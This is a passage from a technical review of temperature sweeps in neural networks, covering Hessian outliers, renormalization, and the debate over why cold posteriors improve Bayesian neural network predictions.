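| Small bulk | 90 | differences between pairs of a true class and another possible label |
| Main bulk | the rest | differences between images within these groups |

Papyan tested these attributions by subtracting each component and checking that the matching part of the spectrum disappeared. The components run from what all images share to what distinguishes individual images, the order a resolution setting should follow. A temperature sweep would have plateaus near 0.5, 5 and 50 if the groups were thousands of times apart, but Papyan's pattern is schematic, and the 90 eigenvalues sometimes form a continuous band.

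Meterez and colleagues found about one large curvature per token in the vocabulary, which fits this picture because a language model chooses among tokens as a classifier chooses among classes. But classes cannot explain every outlier. Arjevani points out that networks trained on regression with a single output also have outliers, whose number grows with the dimension of the problem. Much larger models are still hard to measure in enough detail. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the spectrum of a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model using ten Lanczos steps, too few to resolve layers like those Papyan found.

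Entropy-SGD, a training method from 2016, treated the localization strength as the scale. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, replaced the loss at w with minus the "local entropy",

F(w) = log ∫ exp( −L(w′) − (γ/2)|w′ − w|² ) dw′.

This is minus the free energy of the localized posterior centred on w, with τ = 1. Where the loss is a quadratic bowl of curvature μ, the smoothed loss has curvature γμ/(γ + μ). At γ = 1, a curvature of 100 becomes 0.99, while one of 0.01 becomes 0.0099. Smoothing therefore flattens narrow valleys and barely changes wide ones. The smoothed curvature is γ times the fraction that the same direction contributes to the soft count, but the fine details here are the steep directions, whereas the finer details that appear on cooling in a temperature sweep are the shallow ones.

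Chaudhari and colleagues called γ the "scope" and raised it during some training runs to explore finer scales. The benefit of raising it is unclear, because test error in those runs was about the same as with ordinary training, at 1.37% against 1.39% for a simple digit classifier and 7.81% against 7.71% on CIFAR-10. The small improvements on text came from runs with a fixed γ. Chaudhari and colleagues also multiplied the sampler's noise by at most 0.001, so the inner chains mostly moved downhill.

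### Coarse-graining

Renormalization, a set of methods from physics, gives "scale" a stricter meaning. Physicists remove the fine details of a system, a step called coarse-graining, and adjust the remaining description so that it still makes the right large-scale predictions. They then repeat these steps and track how the description changes.

Take a long row of small magnets that each point up or down, with neighbours that tend to align with strength K. The correlation between neighbours is tanh K, and between magnets two places apart it is tanh²K. Now leave out every second magnet. The others form a row of the same kind, with a new strength K′ that satisfies

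tanh K′ = tanh²K.

Starting from K = 1, the strength falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. After three steps, the description includes only an eighth of the magnets, but it still gives their correlations exactly.

Heating the magnets also lowers K, which is the alignment energy divided by the temperature. Making them 51% hotter lowers K from 1 to 0.66, as one step of coarse-graining does. But heating changes the magnets themselves, reducing the correlation between magnets two places apart from 0.58 to 0.34. Coarse-graining preserves that correlation because it changes only how the magnets are described. Raising a network's sampling temperature is more like heating. It can destroy fine structure, but it does not provide a smaller description that predicts what the intact network will do.

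Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want such descriptions for neural networks. Their group includes Vaintrob, who proposed that temperature sorts circuits by efficiency. The group would measure a behaviour that matters, discard fine details of the network, and bound how much those details could change the behaviour. This bound would help rule out dangerous behaviour hidden in the details.

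But a network has no obvious equivalent of the distance between magnets. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates, including the length of context, the eigenvalues of a network's internal correlations and the noise level in image generators. They expect that a single natural scale, if one exists, will combine several of these and be "more complicated than a single hyperparameter". Their example of such a hyperparameter is the size of a sparse autoencoder. As the autoencoder grows, a general "scientist" feature splits into features for Einstein, Turing and others, but these splits may not match divisions the network uses.

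### One temperature or several scales?

Changing the temperature closely resembles one version of renormalization. In *Bayesian Renormalization*, Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023) define scale by how easily data can distinguish two models. With n data points, two parameter settings can be told apart along a direction of Fisher curvature μ only if they differ by at least roughly 1/√(nμ). For n = 10,000, that is 0.01 when μ = 1 and 1 when μ = 0.0001. Discarding data increases this distance, so differences along the flattest directions become undetectable first. Lowering τ has the same effect, since τ = nβ. Berman and colleagues applied the idea to a small autoencoder by removing parameters in order of their Fisher information.

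Merullo and colleagues' edit resembles one such step in a far larger model, but without adjusting the remaining weights. By the standard of Greenspan and colleagues, it works for some behaviours and not for others. Removing the flat directions preserves logic but not arithmetic, and the model loses a third of its success on word problems, so these directions can't be dismissed as irrelevant detail.

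The results of Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a single global temperature is not enough to separate memorised text from general skills. The same curvature cutoff separated the two in some layers but not in others, and how well it worked depended on the data used to compute the curvatures. Using a separate temperature for each layer, or sampling on selected data, might work where a global temperature fails.

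Few experiments have applied coarse-graining itself to a trained network. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) applied it to grokking. It arranged 500 neurons so that strongly connected ones were close together, merged neighbouring pairs into 250 blocks, and tracked changes in two numbers that summarize the connections. It then used a linear fit near the transition to calculate how quickly small differences in these numbers grow or shrink when the neurons merge. Merging neurons is real coarse-graining, unlike changing the temperature, but the two numbers describe the network's connections, not its behaviour. A stronger test would check whether the 250 blocks predict the accuracy of the original 500 neurons on unseen examples, before and after the network groks.

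## The cold posterior effect in Bayesian neural networks

Researchers ran most temperature sweeps on neural networks to find the temperature at which a network predicts best. They scored the predictions but did not examine what the network had learned.

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many parameter settings drawn from the posterior. If the prior and the likelihood (the probability the model gives to the labels) are both correct, the ordinary posterior should predict best on average. But colder posteriors often predict better, and researchers have debated why since 2020.

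In these experiments, T = 1 is the ordinary posterior, so τ = n/T. With 50,000 training images, T = 1 means τ = 50,000, already about eleven times colder than the temperature given by Watanabe's rule. Most of the experiments divide the whole exponent by T, including the prior. Setting T = 0.1 is then equivalent to counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten.

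### The first careful sweeps

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled the weights of two networks at a range of temperatures. For the first, a ResNet-20 trained on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, they gave every weight a standard Gaussian prior and ran a version of SGLD with momentum for 1,500 passes through the data, which produced an ensemble of 27 networks. For the second, a small classifier that judges whether a film review is positive, they used 20,000 training reviews and produced an ensemble of seven networks.

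At T = 1, the image ensemble classified 88.2% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single network from ordinary training. Cooling below T = 0.1 improved accuracy and cross-entropy, and the ensemble still beat the single network even at T = 0.0001. The text classifier scored 82.0% at T = 1 and did best between about T = 0.01 and T = 0.2.

Other researchers had used cold posteriors before, sometimes by accident. In one paper, a coding mistake set the temperature to 1/√n. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

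"How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?" first tests whether an inaccurate sampler causes the effect. If the sampler works properly, the momentum of every weight follows a known Gaussian, so the size of the momentum can be used to check the sampler's temperature. About 98.9% of the readings for the image network and 95.4% of those for the text classifier fell within the range that should contain 99% of them. The paper also compares the sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on tiny networks, using 100 data points generated by the model itself, and both methods did best at T = 1. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect in the large networks. The paper also estimates that even an infinite ensemble at T = 1 would do worse than a cold ensemble.

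These checks do not rule out every sampling error. A chain could have the right momentum throughout without ever leaving one region of parameter space, and the tiny networks may be much easier to sample than ResNet-20.

### Long chains and data augmentation

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) replaced the approximate sampler with full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Each draw for CIFAR-10 took 70,248 small steps, each using the gradient on all 40,960 training images. The run produced 720 draws from three chains and used more computation than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

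They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. At T = 1, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a single trained network and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. So the posterior at T = 1 can beat ordinary training when neither uses augmentation. But the single network Wenzel's group trained with augmentation did better than all three.

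They varied the temperature with this sampler only on the film reviews, testing six values of T from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and likelihood were both best at T = 1. When they ran the original code of Wenzel and colleagues on the same task with its default settings, accuracy at T = 1 was 85.5%, compared with about 81% in the earlier paper. The effect in the text classifier may therefore have come partly from the sampler's settings.

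On CIFAR-10 the original code did reproduce the effect, so Izmailov and colleagues used it to look for the cause. They ran it with and without data augmentation. They also replaced batch normalization, which makes each image's prediction depend on the rest of its batch, with a method that treats each image separately.

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 |
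|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| By image | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| By batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| By image | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it, whichever normalization they used. However, they tested only two temperatures, which is too few to locate an optimum. Wenzel and colleagues had obtained a slightly different result without augmentation or batch normalization, with accuracy rising from 87.1% at T = 1 to 87.8% at T = 0.0193 while the cross-entropy hardly changed. Both groups agree that most of the benefit of cooling disappears without augmentation.

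One explanation is that data augmentation makes the posterior undercount the data. The sampler uses a different version of an image on each pass, so the image's loss is averaged over its versions and the image still counts as one data point. If four versions of an image were as informative as four separate photographs, the image should count four times, and T = 1/4 would correct the weight. A mirrored photograph of a cat adds less information than a new one, so the right correction would be smaller, with T closer to 1.

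Wenzel and colleagues had argued against such a correction. They treat the choice of version as a hidden variable in a proper probabilistic model, so the averaged loss approximates that model's likelihood without any change to n. Work by Nabarro and colleagues in 2022 also counts against a simple counting error. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) reports that Nabarro and colleagues found the effect can persist even with a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors on its own, so augmentation is not the only possible cause.

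### Labels that are cleaner than the model expects

Curation is the careful selection of examples for a data set. The creators of CIFAR-10 told their labellers to leave out doubtful images, and one of the creators then checked every label. Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that the likelihood should account for this curation.

Suppose that S people label each image independently, and that an image enters the data set only if they all agree. If the network gives the label "cat" a probability p for one labeller, the probability that all S choose "cat" is p^S. This raises the likelihood to the power S, which is the same as tempering it with T = 1/S. With four labellers, the likelihood ratio between a network that gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.6 is 5.1 per image, compared with 1.5 for one labeller.

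Aitchison first tested the idea on artificial data. The best temperature was roughly 1/S, where S is the number of simulated labellers. But when the test also included the inputs on which labellers disagreed, and scored them with the full model of curation, the best temperature returned to about 1. Both tests used the same kind of training data and tempered posteriors, so the best temperature depended on which inputs were tested and how they were scored.

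He then used Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images, each classified by about 50 people. One data set contained 12,500 random images, and the other contained the 12,500 on which people agreed most. Cooling changed the test error and the log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the curated images, but by only about 20% on the random ones. This is good evidence that curation matters, although the curated images are also easier to classify, which could contribute to the difference.

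Another test used the CIFAR-10 test images, each of which about 50 people had relabelled. Training on a single label per image gave a strong cold posterior effect, and training on all the labels almost removed it. This result is less informative than it seems, because if 50 people agree on an image, their labels contribute 50 times the log-probability of one label. Using all of them therefore already has the same effect on the likelihood as setting T = 1/50.

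In a more independent test, Aitchison added wrong labels. As the label noise increased, the cold posterior effect disappeared and eventually reversed, with better performance near T = 1. This result is expected if cooling helps because real labels are unusually reliable, but it does not show that the labels are reliable because labellers agreed on them.

Curation also explains only part of the effect, as *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes. Some of the effect remained on the random galaxy images. CIFAR-10 is equally curated with or without augmentation, yet cooling to T = 0.1 made the predictions of Izmailov and colleagues worse when they used no augmentation.

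*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) traces a similar problem to the prior. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels that more data cannot remove. A prior on the weights implies a belief about this randomness, because it determines how confident a typical network is before training.

In one two-class model, the probability that a second label for the same input would differ from the first was 2% at T = 1 and about 0.4% at T = 0.01. If people almost never disagree about an image, the colder model describes the labels better. In the same study, cooling also improved the predictions of a Gaussian process, the limit of an infinitely wide network, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The cold posterior effect therefore does not require a finite network or SGLD.

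### A cold posterior as an ordinary posterior

These explanations suggest that a cold posterior may be the ordinary posterior of a better model. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, proves a version of this for tempering that leaves the prior alone. Let p(y|x,w) be the probability that a network with weights w gives to label y for input x. Define

Z(x,w) = Σ p(y|x,w)^(1/T),

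where the sum runs over all possible labels y. At T = 1, Z is 1. Multiplying and dividing by Z for every training input gives

p(w) ∏ p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w)^(1/T) = [ p(w) ∏ Z(xᵢ,w) ] × ∏ [ p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w)^(1/T) / Z(xᵢ,w) ].

The left side is the tempered posterior, up to a constant. On the right, the last product is a proper likelihood because its probabilities sum to 1, and the first bracket acts as a new prior. The tempered posterior is therefore the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood and prior.

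Consider two classes at T = 0.5. If the original network gives a label a probability of 0.7, the new likelihood gives it 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The new prior favours confident networks because it includes a factor Z for each training input. Z is 0.82 when the network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 when it gives 0.5 and 0.5. Over 100 training inputs, this favours a network that is 90% confident everywhere over one that always gives 0.5 and 0.5 by a factor of about 10²¹, whether or not the confident network's answers are right.

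Both changes are necessary. Wilson and Izmailov claimed in 2020 that changing the likelihood was enough, but Wenzel and colleagues pointed out that Z depends on the weights, so it cannot be dropped. Wenzel's group considered assigning the missing probability, 1 − Z, to an extra label that can never occur, but rejected this as contrary to Bayesian principles. In Aitchison's model, however, the extra label represents cases in which the labellers disagree.

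A Bayesian might still object that the new prior depends on the training inputs, so it changes whenever someone adds an image. Zhang accepts such priors because they use the inputs but not the labels. Either way, the identity shows that cooling can have the same effect as changing the model.

### The Gaussian case

For regression with Gaussian noise, the prior does not change at all. If the network predicts f and the noise variance is σ², the likelihood is proportional to exp(−(y − f)²/(2σ²)). Raising it to the power 1/T gives

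exp( −(y − f)² / (2Tσ²) ),

which is again a Gaussian, with variance Tσ². Its normalizing constant is the same for every setting of the weights, so it cancels. Tempering the likelihood therefore does nothing except replace σ² by Tσ². (Zhang has T²σ² here, which is a slip.)

Suppose we want to estimate a single number w from ten measurements with average m. The prior on w has mean 0 and variance 1.

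| Posterior for w | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 1, T = 1 | 0.909m | 0.0909 |
| Noise variance 1, only the likelihood tempered to T = 0.1 | 0.990m | 0.0099 |
| Noise variance 0.1, T = 1 | 0.990m | 0.0099 |
| Noise variance 1, prior and likelihood both tempered to T = 0.1 | 0.909m | 0.0091 |

The second and third rows are identical, so someone who assumed ten times too much noise could get the posterior for the right noise level by cooling the likelihood alone. Tempering the prior as well gives a distribution with the same mean as the untempered posterior and a tenth of its variance. This is the ordinary posterior when the noise and prior variances are both 0.1.

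If the noise variance v is unknown, cooling multiplies the prior by v^(−n(1/T − 1)/2). With 100 data points and T = 0.5, halving v multiplies its prior weight by 2⁵⁰, so cooling strongly favours models with low noise variance.

The equivalence holds for the posterior over the weights but not always for the predictions. Researchers usually temper the posterior but still predict with the original likelihood, so a cold network combines one model's weights with another's noise level. Even perfectly corrected weights would leave the predictions with too much noise.

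### Priors and approximate inference

The weight prior could also be poor for reasons unrelated to label noise. Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 networks from their prior and found that each one assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to just a few classes, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing the labels. But neither changing the prior's variance nor scaling it to the size of each layer removed the cold posterior effect.

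The shape of the prior may matter more than its width. Fortuin and colleagues found in 2022, according to Cheng and colleagues, that priors with heavier tails, which allow a few weights to be very large, could improve predictions and weaken the effect. That study used stochastic-gradient sampling. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the film reviews and saw little difference between priors. Accuracy at T = 1 was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic and 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians.

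Cheng and colleagues tested four priors with seven less compute-intensive methods of approximating the posterior, on three image datasets without augmentation and at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The choice of prior hardly affected the results, even though the priors had very different tails, while the choice of method mattered much more.

Mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by a Gaussian with independent weights, showed a strong cold posterior effect. The Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the curvature at the trained weights, gave mixed results. Other methods train a group of networks that repel one another. Temperature made little difference when the repulsion acted on the networks' weights, and slightly more when it acted on their predictions.

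The effect is strong in variational inference, probably because the approximation spreads the predictions too widely. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Odgers and colleagues, which found that mean-field inference can overestimate the variance of the predictions and that cooling partly corrects this. If so, the best temperature reflects an error in the approximation, as the threshold in tempered linear networks did.

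SGLD can err in the same direction. Izmailov and colleagues note that large steps and batch noise usually widen the distribution SGLD samples, so a nominal T = 1 may correspond to a higher temperature, which cooling corrects. But approximation error cannot be the whole cause either, because Zhang found cold posterior effects in linear regression, where one can calculate the posterior exactly.

The study by Cheng and colleagues is also limited, because they kept each prior's settings fixed, tuned the methods for accuracy and did not include any Markov chain sampler. Their result therefore does not contradict the earlier finding about heavy tails, which came from such a sampler.

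### Underfitting

Zhang uses one description, underfitting, to cover several of these causes. A posterior underfits if another posterior does better on both the training data and the test data. When only the likelihood is tempered, cooling always improves the average fit to the training data. This follows from the same relation between average loss and variance that gave the second form of the LLC estimator. If cooling also improves the test predictions, the posterior at T = 1 underfits by definition.

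The argument is correct, but it doesn't identify a cause. Cooling lowers the training loss for any model, so finding that the posterior underfits adds little to the observation that cooling helps on test data. The argument is useful because it corrects the idea that any wrong model should produce a cold posterior effect. In linear regression with known data, Zhang shows that cooling helps when the model assumes too much noise and warming helps when it assumes too little. Adlam and colleagues found the same in a simulation with 100 data points and a true noise level of 0.1. The best temperature was below 1 when they assumed a noise level of 1, exactly 1 when they assumed 0.1, and above 1 when they assumed 0.01.

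The LLC indicates roughly how large the underfitting can be, because the average extra loss per training example is the LLC estimate divided by τ. If the estimate is 10,000 at both temperatures and there are 50,000 examples, the draws have an extra loss of 0.2 per example at T = 1 and 0.02 at T = 0.1. A loss of 0.2 is large for a classifier that can fit its training images almost perfectly. Averaging over many draws can compensate for the extra loss of each one, but not necessarily completely.

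Researchers still disagree about how network size changes the cold posterior effect. Zhang argues that larger models are flexible enough to fit well at T = 1, so the effect should weaken as they grow. But in simple networks on CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues found that the best-performing temperature was lower for deeper and wider networks. They suspected that the unintended effects of the prior become stronger with size.

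### What the best temperature measures

In the regression model of Adlam and colleagues, one can calculate exactly what the best temperature means. They temper the prior and the likelihood together and let the noise in the predictions shrink as well. The prediction for a test point then has the same mean m at every temperature, and its variance is Ts², where s² is the variance at T = 1. The average negative log-likelihood of the test points is, up to a constant,

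½ log T + (1/T) × ( average of (y − m)² / (2s²) ).

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

best T = average of (y − m)² / s².

The best temperature is the average squared error divided by the squared error that the model predicted. If the errors are typically a third as large as predicted, the best temperature is 1/9. It doesn't indicate which patterns the model has learned, because the model's mean predictions are the same at every temperature. Models that had learned entirely different functions could have the same best temperature, which could also change with the test set.

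In classification tests by Izmailov and colleagues, cooling raised accuracy by about four percentage points when the training data were augmented. Making the ensemble's final probabilities more extreme could not have caused this gain, because it would not have changed which class was most probable. Cooling must have changed what the sampled networks compute, or at least how badly the sampling noise damaged them. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether cooling repaired this damage or led to a different solution.

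Most of these sweeps divide the whole exponent by T. In a quadratic bowl, lowering T this way narrows the distribution by the same factor in every direction, so the loss constrains the same directions at every temperature. Such a sweep could reveal different structure only if the loss departs from the quadratic shape or the sampler switches between solutions.

The best temperature also varies with the test data. Izmailov and colleagues found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at T = 1 was only 70.9% accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.8% for SGLD. On handwritten digits with strong added noise, individual draws at T = 1 classified about 20% correctly, while an ordinarily trained network classified nearly 60% correctly. Cooling to T = 0.001 closed this gap. In spherical Boltzmann machines, however, the best temperature was higher for less familiar test data. The best temperature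 for unusual data therefore does not indicate a particular kind of learned structure.

### Measuring structure during such a sweep

Cold posterior sweeps could still provide evidence about structure if researchers measured more than predictions. One advantage over localized sampling is that the prior does not hold the draws near a trained network, so a chain can in principle move to a different kind of solution when the temperature changes.

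The experiments with wrong labels would be a good place to start, because a network can reproduce a random wrong label only by memorizing it. By Vaintrob's account, memorized examples should fail when τ drops below about n, which is equivalent to T rising above about 1. One could record, at each temperature, how many of the wrong training labels the individual draws reproduce and how many correct labels they predict for new images. If raising the temperature removed the memorized labels while the draws could still classify new images correctly, it would have separated memorization from general learning. If both abilities declined together, the sampler would probably just have damaged the network.

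Counting how many noisy labels the networks reproduce would also help interpret the reversal that Aitchison found. Warmer posteriors may do better with noisy labels because they no longer memorize them, or because they are less confident. The count would separate these two effects, which are combined in the test score.

A network with a known circuit would allow a more direct test. One could sample networks at several temperatures, remove the circuit from each, and check whether the loss of accuracy changes suddenly at some temperature. The samples would need to be tested individually, because an ensemble can predict well even if many of its members have lost the circuit. Izmailov and colleagues found test images for which some samples gave the true label a probability near 1 and others a probability near 0.

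The variance of the training loss would take less computation to record. When one tempers only the likelihood, dividing this variance by T² gives the variance form of the LLC estimate at each temperature. A peak in this estimate could indicate that two solutions were competing, if the chains moved freely between them. In the longest runs of Izmailov and colleagues, the chains largely agreed in their predictions, but some of their weights still differed clearly between chains.

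Wenzel's, Izmailov's and Cheng's groups scored accuracy, likelihood and calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy), but did not measure circuits or the LLC across their sweeps. Izmailov and colleagues came closest when they plotted the text classifier's likelihood at T = 10, 1 and 0.1, each time on a plane through three draws. The surface was much steeper at the colder settings. But each plane passed through different draws, and dividing the log-likelihood by a smaller T should steepen the surface anyway, so the plots do not show that colder sampling reached a different solution.

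*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* cooled the posterior of a network with ten hidden units, under an ordinary prior, and tracked the network's structure by counting its effective units. A similar measurement in ResNet-20 would need a quantity that identifies its solutions as clearly as this count does in the small network.
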